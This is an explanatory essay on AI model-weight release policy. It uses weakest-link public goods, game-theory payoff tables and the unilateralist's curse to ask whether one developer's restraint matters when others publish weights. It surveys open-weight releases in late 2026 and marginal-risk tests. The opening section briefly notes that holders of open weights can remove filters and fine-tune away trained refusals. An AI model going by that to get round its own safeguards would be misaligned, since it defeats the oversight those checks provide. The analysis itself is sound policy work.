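# Withholding AI model weights when any one developer can release them

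## Why one developer's release can undo everyone else's restraint

Withholding an AI model means keeping its weights private. The weights are the numerical parameters that the model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer that withholds them may still sell access to the model over the internet, or may reserve it for its own staff. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it and modify it. Some developers withhold a model because they fear what strangers would do with it. This protects the public only while every other organisation able to build a similar model also withholds its own, because a would-be misuser needs just one published copy.

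### What publishing weights allows

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, training data and code anyone can download. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can filter what goes in and comes out, watch for suspicious use and fix a flaw for every user at once. Someone who has the weights can avoid the monitoring and the fixes, remove the filters, and undo the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, hackers like open weights because they can run the model locally and change its settings.

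The same freedom also has large benefits, which people lose when developers withhold weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, outside researchers can look for faults, and a small laboratory can build on a system that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, which stops casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open weights "come with no undo button". They doubt that licence terms do much to make up for this, since Chinese military users allegedly used Meta's model even though its licence forbade military use.

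Most proposals would have developers withhold weights only above a threshold, which is a stated level of capability or risk. A capable developer is an organisation able to train a model at or above that threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer capable developers.

A comparable model is one that gives a would-be misuser roughly the same help as the model someone is considering releasing. Whether two models are comparable depends on the task. Amazon (2026) tested rival models when it launched its open-weight model Ergo. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI scored 77.9, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks, Astra scored 67.9 and Kimi 35.7. Someone could therefore treat the two as comparable for help with code but not for help with science.

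### The weakest link

A public good benefits everyone together, and nobody can keep that benefit from anyone else. Economists usually assumed that the supply of such a good was the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) analyzes other rules. The supply equals the smallest individual contribution under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule.

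Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each inhabitant builds the dyke along their own shore. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* gives the rule as G = min{gᵢ}, where gᵢ is the height inhabitant i builds and G is the protection everyone gets. If five households build to three metres and a sixth builds to one, the island is protected only to one metre, and the extra two metres the five households built are wasted. Disease eradication has the same structure, since polio remains a threat everywhere until every country has stopped it.

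Suppose each developer is willing to publish models up to some level of capability. Misusers can then download the strongest model anyone has published, so the least cautious developer determines how much danger everyone faces. Özcan and colleagues found that this was the case in mid-2025, when one company could publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly.

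Hirshleifer's conclusion was fairly hopeful. He found that under-provision is much less severe under the weakest-link rule than for goods that depend on the sum of contributions. An islander cannot shirk and rely on the neighbours' dykes, because a low stretch floods its builder too. There are two reasons to be less hopeful about model weights. First, a developer that publishes may gain users, reputation and influence over what others build, whereas an islander who builds low saves only some labour and earth. Second, the victims of a misused model will mostly have no connection with its developer, whereas the islander is flooded along with everyone else.

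Brooks raises a different objection, arguing that the island does not really follow the weakest-link rule because an inhabitant can build a wall around their whole plot. On Brooks's square island with two inhabitants, each has a shoreline two side-lengths long, while a wall around the whole plot would be three side-lengths long. The full wall costs 50% more, but it keeps its owner dry whatever the neighbour does.

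The equivalent here is defences that work regardless of who holds the model. Bengio and colleagues list several, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups against cyberattacks, though they find little evidence on how well such measures work against AI-assisted attacks. To the extent that they work, the least cautious developer matters less. Economists also describe a milder "weaker-link" case, in which the lowest contribution matters most but higher ones still help. If withholding is such a case, it has residual value, meaning that it still achieves something after a comparable model is released.

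### Three reasons why a developer might release

The weakest-link rule describes what follows from a release but doesn't explain why a developer would release a model that others think dangerous. There are at least three quite different reasons, each with its own remedy.

One developer may release weights that another would withhold because they honestly disagree about the evidence, even if they want the same outcome. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned versions of them for harmful use and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. Another team could look at the same tests and worry because, as Bengio and colleagues note, evaluators still struggle to measure how robust a safeguard is. A fine would be a poor response, since it would punish a sincere mistake as heavily as a cynical release, and the developer that releases may even be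 right. Shared evidence, joint testing and a rule about whose judgement counts address the problem directly. Without such a rule, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, a tendency known as the unilateralist's curse.

Another is conflict of interest, where the developers agree about the danger but each would still rather be the one that releases. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell in the table below gives developer A's payoff, then developer B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

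| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B withholds, developer A gets 3 by withholding and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by withholding and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each when both could have had 3 by withholding. Promising each other to withhold does not help, because each still gains by breaking the promise. Barrett (1999), writing about cooperation between states, concludes that when the players meet only once, the collective good is lost if they decide separately.

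Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose an authority imposes a fine f on every release. If the other developer withholds, releasing then yields 4 − f and withholding yields 3. If the other developer releases, releasing yields 1 − f and withholding yields 0. Any fine larger than 1 makes withholding the better choice in both cases, as would a reward of the same size for withholding. Either one requires somebody with the power to collect the fine or pay the reward.

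The remaining reason is lack of assurance. Both developers would prefer that neither released, but neither is sure the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a hare if he suspects the others will.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
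| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B withholds, A now does best by withholding too, which gets it 4 instead of 3. If B releases, A does best by releasing, which gets it 2 instead of 0. It is therefore stable for both developers to withhold and also for both to release, and which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let p be the probability A assigns to B withholding. On average, A gets 4p by withholding and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, by releasing, so withholding is better for A only when p is greater than two-thirds.

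This gets harder with more developers. Suppose A faces six rivals who decide independently, and a release by any one of them spoils restraint for all. A must then believe that each rival is about 93.5 per cent likely to withhold for the chance that all six do so to exceed two-thirds. The textbook version of the weakest-link game, which Brooks reproduces, is also a stag hunt, and the economists who wrote it thought it "sensible" to expect both players to contribute. That is a reasonable guess with two players, but much less so with seven.

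In a stag hunt, developers want the good outcome even without a penalty. They lack information about each other, so inspection can be enough, as can a conditional commitment, which is a promise that binds only as long as named others keep the same one. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), a formal treatment of cooperation between countries, shows that self-enforcing arrangements for weaker-link goods can leave the parties better off.

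The two tables differ only in whether a developer that releases alone does better than it would if every developer held back. Outsiders cannot easily observe this, and a developer that intends to release regardless has a strong incentive to claim that it would hold back if the others did.

Even a sincere condition can be too vague to act on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that American companies can slow their work only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones allows. He was discussing the pace of development, but the same reasoning applies to weights. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer, so a rival cannot offer assurance on that condition.

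### Who can publish strong weights in late 2026

In early December 2026, the strongest open weights come from China. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 on 27 July, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that developers anywhere could download, run and adapt it. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked it first among open-weight models, about three months behind the best closed model.

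Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, open-sourced GLM-5.3 in August. Xiaomi open-sourced its MiMo-V2.6 models in September (TechNode, 2026, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*). *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* (Homeland Security Newswire) lists DeepSeek and MiniMax among the companies that publish capable models every few months. MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December and plans to release its weights (Global Times, *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*).

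Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private but released those of a much smaller one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December. Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber abilities before releasing it in November. Ding and Anderson link such caution to a Chinese government proposal to restrict exports of AI tools built for attack.

In the United States, Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it first among American open-weight models. Meta offers Muse Spark Open. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models in 2025 but keeps GPT-6 Astra closed. Google publishes its smaller Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Anthropic publishes no weights. In France, Mistral has released Mistral Large 4 as an open-weight model.

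Some countries that appear to have national models have no capable developer in the sense used here. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest Japanese model when it appeared in March, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Their makers could adapt strong weights because DeepSeek and Alibaba had published them.

How many developers count as capable depends on the threshold. On the index that Raschka uses, the best closed model scored 368 on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323. No model with published weights had crossed 350, but a Chinese company and an American one had both crossed 320 within the previous month. The index measures general ability, so it is only a rough measure of danger.

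Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and a reported delay to Z.ai's releases as a result. If those rules hold, fewer Chinese developers may reach the next threshold on time.

### Five views and three questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a cautious developer or government should do. Five views recur:

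- Withholding is futile once someone else has released a comparable model, because the misuser already has what they need.
- One developer's restraint still helps, for example by buying time or by leaving misusers with fewer and weaker models.
- Developers should agree to withhold together, so that none of them pays for caution alone.
- Governments must set a limit and enforce it, since voluntary agreement cannot bind a holdout, a developer or state that stays outside.
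- Control of a chokepoint, a resource that many depend on and few control, can stand in for universal agreement. Advanced chips, cloud services and hosting sites are the usual candidates.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how much harm a second comparable release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If this marginal risk is close to zero, there is a strong case that withholding is futile from the day of the first release. The second is whether releases and restraint spread between rivals. A developer that publishes shares responsibility for later releases if its own made them easier to justify, and a developer that withholds has more effect if rivals copy its caution. The third is whether a group's effort to keep results secret has ever survived a member's defection. AI has too short a record to answer that, but scientists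 in other fields have tried to keep dangerous results secret, and some of their colleagues refused to go along.

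## The unilateralist's curse: why the most optimistic developer decides

When any one developer can publish a model's weights, honest disagreement about whether to release them is enough to make a harmful release more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this tendency. In one of its examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by emitting sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone.

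They also give real cases, including a magazine's decision to publish the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. The clearest is from Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, expecting that they "could do little harm". Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

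Decisions about model weights work the same way. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, each developer decides whether to release based solely on its own judgement. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should openly release advanced models.

### How the model works

Let V* be the true value of publishing a set of weights, counting the benefits and harms to everyone. If V* is negative, the release would do more harm than good. No developer can observe V* directly, so each runs its own tests and arrives at an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, d. The errors are independent across developers, and F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x. Each developer publishes if its estimate is above zero.

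Suppose the release would do harm, so V* is negative. A developer gets this wrong only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d must exceed −V*. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that the developer correctly holds back is F(−V*). The probability that all N developers hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them publishes is therefore:

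P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

If a release has V* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.841. A lone developer would therefore publish by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With five developers, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58 per cent. The table gives the formula's results for a mildly harmful, a harmful and a very harmful release.

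| True value of the release | 1 developer | 4 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 21% |

The left-hand column is in standard deviations of a developer's error, so the results depend on how bad a release is relative to how uncertain the developers are. If their tests were twice as noisy, a release worth −2 would happen as often as one worth −1 does here. With five developers, the expected loss, which is the probability of release multiplied by the harm, is 0.42 for the mildly harmful release, 0.58 for the harmful one and 0.22 for the very harmful one. The curse therefore does the most expected harm when a release is bad but not obviously so.

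The bias in this model comes entirely from the rule that one decision to publish is enough. The developers are neither greedy nor reckless, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. The rule does no damage when a release is good, because only one developer has to see its merits. If V* = +1, the probability that at least one of five developers will publish is more than 99.9 per cent.

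A higher threshold weakens the curse because fewer developers can build a model that reaches it. A release worth −1 happens 29 per cent of the time with two capable developers and 82 per cent of the time with ten.

### Why the highest estimate misleads

Auction theorists knew a version of this problem as the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner pays too much, and the overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders. Bidders want the item for themselves, while the developers in the model care about the common good, but in both cases the highest estimate determines the outcome.

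If five developers estimate the value of a release with standard normal errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value. With ten developers, it is 1.54 above. The most optimistic of five developers will therefore, on average, estimate that a release worth −1 is slightly beneficial.

The group can make better use of the same estimates by taking a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. In the example above, each of the five developers judges the harmful release correctly 84 per cent of the time, so a majority would approve it only 3 per cent of the time. When any one developer can release the weights, adding developers instead makes a harmful release more likely.

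### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under it, anyone who could act alone and wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act, by just enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The most obvious remedy is for developers to share test results and reasoning before any of them releases a model. If five developers averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would release the harmful model about 1 per cent of the time. However, sharing takes time, and a developer may not know who else has a comparable model. The evidence may also be dangerous, for instance if it shows exactly how a model helped someone make a pathogen more transmissible.

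People also keep disagreeing after seeing the same evidence. After researchers synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of people.

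Opinions about open weights differ even more. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to help amateurs make bioweapons might kill 100,000 people a year in expectation, but still concludes that the benefits are larger because these models would reduce later risks, such as humans losing control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release weights capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open weights and expects them to pose a limited takeover threat. More biology tests would not settle the disagreement, because much of it is about how open models affect risks that have yet to appear.

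The second remedy requires no communication. Each developer assumes that its estimate is the highest in the group, because its decision makes a difference only when everyone else has held back. Experienced bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires, assuming that the true values of possible releases also follow a standard normal distribution. Each developer should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two developers, or 1 when there are four.

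If all four developers use the higher bar, a release worth −1 happens only when at least one developer's error exceeds 2. The probability of this is about 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when each trusts its own estimate. The higher bar also slightly reduces the chance of a release worth +1, from almost certain to 94 per cent. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when identical developers share a goal and cannot communicate, none can do better by departing alone from the best common strategy.

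The full benefit depends on every developer taking part. If one of the four developers raises its bar to 1 and the other three keep theirs unchanged, the probability of the harmful release falls only from 50 to 42 per cent. A developer also has to know how many others could release a comparable model and reduce all the harms and benefits to a single number. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this will often be infeasible.

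The remaining remedy is for a developer to defer to a group or an institution, even while privately disagreeing. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule about who decides will remove the curse if everyone obeys it. The paper's example is letting the tallest person decide, which would work because the group would then make mistakes only as often as one person does. A majority vote is better, and a developer that cannot arrange one can still consider how the others would vote.

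Deferring to the law is simpler, and a developer might do it anyway. But Bostrom and colleagues note that without international law, the same problem reappears between countries. If each country decides whether its own developers may publish, the country with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to allow it.

Someone also has to decide who votes. If only capable developers vote, this leaves out organisations that thought such models too dangerous to build, as well as the people a misused model would harm. But outsiders may be unable to judge without seeing the hazardous details. There is also a case for excluding a developer that would publish whatever the result, since it would influence the others without accepting the same limit.

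### When one member can block a good release

If a group instead requires unanimity, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

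A single AI developer cannot normally stop another from publishing. But one party could mistakenly block a beneficial release if developers signed an agreement giving each of them a veto, or if a law required several agencies to approve a release. The next table compares decision rules for five developers with independent, standard normal errors. For each rule, it gives the probability that they publish a harmful release worth −1 and the probability that they publish a beneficial one worth +1.

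| Rule | Harmful release published | Beneficial release published |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 58% | almost 100% |
| Any one can veto | almost 0% | 42% |
| One named developer decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Giving every developer a veto is as bad for good releases as unilateral action is for harmful ones, because users would lose the benefits of wrongly blocked weights. But a harmful release is the more permanent mistake, since a group can reconsider a release it has blocked but cannot take back weights it has published. This is a reason to require somewhat more than a bare majority to release the most dangerous models, but it does not justify giving everyone a veto.

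### Profit, shared tests and rivals' silence

The model assumes that developers share a goal, make independent errors and decide without seeing what the others do, but none of these assumptions is quite true of AI companies.

Companies can profit from publishing model weights. Microsoft (2026) argues in a letter that open weights assure customers they will not be locked into a single provider, which gives a company that offers them a selling point. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a private laboratory's objective as π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm over time and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. Suppose a release would earn 2 and do 20 worth of harm. A laboratory that bears 5 per cent of the harm has a net gain of 1, so it publishes even though it knows exactly how much harm the release will do.

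In the curse model, a developer that gains privately from publishing will publish at a lower estimate of the public value. If each of five developers gains a private benefit of 0.5, each will publish when its estimate exceeds −0.5. The probability of the harmful release worth −1 then rises from 58 to 84 per cent, and with a private benefit of 1 it rises to 97 per cent. Better evidence helps much less here, because a developer with a large enough private gain will publish even when it estimates the harm correctly.

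Distrust between developers can also change the result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the name "unilateralist's curse" to a model of two rivals racing to build advanced AI, in which the actors most worried about catastrophe, and about the other side's weaker safety measures, have the strongest incentive to race. The original curse works differently, because there the actor least worried about the action decides. A company that publishes weights to keep a less careful rival from dominating would be closer to the 2025 model, since worry about the rival drives its decision.

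Developers also rely on some of the same tests. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI used one measure of practical biological knowledge to compare gpt-oss with its own closed model and with open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If every developer uses a test that fails to detect some danger, they will all miss it.

The curse is weaker when developers' errors are correlated. If all five developers always made the same error, they would behave like one developer and go ahead with the harmful release 16 per cent of the time. If half of the variance in their errors were common to all five, the probability would be about 41 per cent.

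Correlation between developers' errors also weakens the remedies. With independent errors, averaging five estimates cuts the probability of the mistake to about 1 per cent, but when half the variance is shared it is still about 10 per cent. Developers that want to benefit from each other's judgement therefore need to use different tests and testers as well as exchange results. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that real agents will probably have non-independent information, and notes that majority voting can tolerate some correlation.

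Timing matters because a developer can often see that its rivals have held back. Suppose developers start out thinking a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each one's assessment is right 75 per cent of the time. If one of five developers gets a favourable result and knows that the other four got unfavourable ones, it should put the probability that the release is good at 1 in 28, or about 4 per cent.

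*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* extends this reasoning with a model that the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer published in 1998. Even a developer that can't observe the others should reason that its choice matters only if they have all withheld their weights. If they withheld because their assessments were unfavourable, it should withhold too. But if every developer reasons this way, they all withhold whatever their assessments, and withholding reveals nothing about what they think. In one stable outcome, developers with unfavourable assessments withhold, and those with favourable assessments publish only some of the time.

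With five developers, 75 per cent accuracy and both kinds of mistake equally bad, each developer with a favourable result publishes about 43 per cent of the time. When release would be harmful, at least one developer publishes about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if each followed its own assessment. With more developers, this probability stays at around 42 per cent, but it approaches certainty if each follows its own assessment. The caution also leaves a good release unpublished 14 per cent of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake only about 10 per cent of the time.

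So rational developers avoid the worst of the curse but still do much worse than developers that vote. There is some evidence that companies can reason this way. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms in federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse. But those firms paid for their own overestimates, whereas most of the harm from a misused model would fall on people other than the developer.

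A developer's silence is also harder to interpret in practice than in the theoretical model. A company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, whatever it believes about the danger. Another may not have finished its tests. Rivals' restraint is good evidence that release is dangerous only if they have a comparable model, have assessed it, and would have released the weights had the assessment been favourable.

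### Lone actors and existing institutions

The most common objection to the principle of conformity is that people who defied the majority have often done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. It argues that punishment, tribal loyalty and the difficulty of finding better methods already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of deference would slow progress. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, it says people should argue about the specific harms.

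Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by past experience, it isn't clear that universal adoption of the principle would have had a net positive effect. In their 2013 version, they acknowledged that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version leaves out Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so.

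"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives several replies to the objection that acting alone has often turned out well. People may remember lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed. The group whose opinion counts could also include people who were unable to act, such as the many members of the public who might have voted for Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. And if past societies were far too deferential, the curse may have done good by pushing in the opposite direction, even though it is a real bias. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky, because its many gambles on science were not independent and so amounted to something like one large bet that happened to pay off.

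These replies imply that the case for the principle depends on how much pressure to conform already exists. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's natural conformity might already offset the curse, in which case a deliberate rule would overcorrect. For open weights, that pressure looks weak, given how often companies publish strong models. Semmelweis and Galileo also differ from a developer that publishes dangerous weights, because other people could examine their claims and reject them, while the developer leaves nobody else the chance to decide.

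The 2013 version also raises the worry that a norm of conformity would help already powerful groups act together. It gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, where society is better off if each boss is inclined to leave whenever he thinks best. If a few AI companies agreed to defer to one another about releases, they might reduce a real danger while protecting their businesses from free models. Including outsiders in the decision would reduce the risk of collusion.

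In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society often manages the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs should pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because their failures do little harm and their successes benefit everyone. Countries negotiate over pollution until the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept the result, sharing information and estimates in the process.

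He argues that individuals need to allow for the curse themselves where such protections are missing, and he names three such areas: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three. There is little data on very rare disasters, so people rely on their theories and their estimates vary more. In the model, this means larger errors, which make a harmful release more likely to look good to somebody.

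Open weights lack the later checks available in Armstrong's drug example. A drug company can stop a trial after a laboratory mistake, and a regulator can withdraw a product from sale. Published weights go straight to everyone, including the people most likely to misuse them, so any check that catches the most optimistic developer's mistake has to come before release.

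## The view that withholding is futile once someone else releases

Once one developer has published a dangerous model, the others have to decide whether withholding their own still achieves anything. Many people in the AI industry and in American politics think it achieves little or does harm. They often combine three claims that need different evidence:

- A comparable model is already public, so another one adds no danger.
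- Someone will soon publish a comparable model, so waiting gains nothing.
- If cautious developers withhold, the world will build on weights from less careful developers or from a rival country.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, makes much of the case for this view in *Model Panic*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and gave access only to a small group of organisations. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same codebases by running several older open-weight models in parallel. Aisle likened these models to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". The institute concludes that a company can restrict access to a model but that "capabilities can flow more freely".

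The R Street Institute makes a similar point about government restrictions. On 12 June the US Commerce Department shut off access to two Anthropic models worldwide for 18 days, and the next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The institute argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi "won't wait for Washington to sort out its access policies".

The Mythos example is good evidence that experts can make up for a weaker model with effort and clever organisation, but weaker evidence about amateurs, because Vidoc and Aisle are professional security firms and were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws.

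### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes the post as a response to a possible American ban on Chinese models. About two dozen companies and groups signed at first, including Meta and IBM, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, though Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that both offer mostly closed models. By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories on its website, including Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive publicly disagreed with parts of Huang's position.

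The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, but they oppose prohibiting publication because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

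That last phrase is the closest the signatories come to saying that withholding is futile. Most of the letter is about the benefits of openness, and a company can sign it while keeping its own best model private, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. Some signatories also have a commercial interest in openness. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

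### A comparable model is already public

The claim that another release adds nothing is a claim about marginal risk. If R is the expected harm from misuse, the marginal risk of a release is:

marginal risk = R(if the developer publishes) − R(if it withholds)

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the risk if the developer publishes them minus the risk if it withholds them, so it depends on what the risk of withholding includes. If a comparable model is already public, the two risks are about equal and the marginal risk is close to zero. If a rival is about to publish one, they will soon be equal. If withholding would push users towards a more dangerous model, the risk of withholding may be larger, which would make the marginal risk negative.

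Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes how much of that harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

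When they applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary analysis, they found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make images of a specific person and the available defences were poor. They warned that the test is not a complete basis for deciding on a release, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

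The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration adopted a similar test in a July 2024 report to the president, which recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them (NTIA 2024). The report counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation.

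The last condition comes closest to the futility argument, but NTIA rejected the conclusion people often draw from it. NTIA wrote that the test "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe ones exist. The test was meant to stop regulators from treating open models more harshly than other systems with similar risks and benefits.

NTIA also pointed out that researchers mostly study models that are already released. Their results provide a baseline but reveal little about the next model, so evidence that would justify withholding it might arrive only after its release. This is a problem for people who want strong evidence before any restriction, such as Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues for permitting powerful open models by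 default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

Ben Brooks based this view partly on a judgement that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". He wrote that in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the judgement needs fresh evidence, at least for cyberattacks. He accepts that governments could require outside testing before a release, which would provide some of that evidence in time to affect the decision to release.

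Developers now use the test too, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with rival open models. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published a joint guide to managing the risks of open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge the added risk to be minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They want developers to measure what a skilled misuser could get from the weights after removing the safeguards, and note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

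The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparisons with a developer's previous open release as a "slippery slope".

The choice of baseline can decide the result even for a single release. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks for models well below them. But a closed model is no substitute for one that runs on a misuser's own computer if the misuser wants to avoid monitoring and filters. A new open model halfway between today's best open and best closed models would look unremarkable compared with the closed one, yet it would be stronger than anything a misuser could already download.

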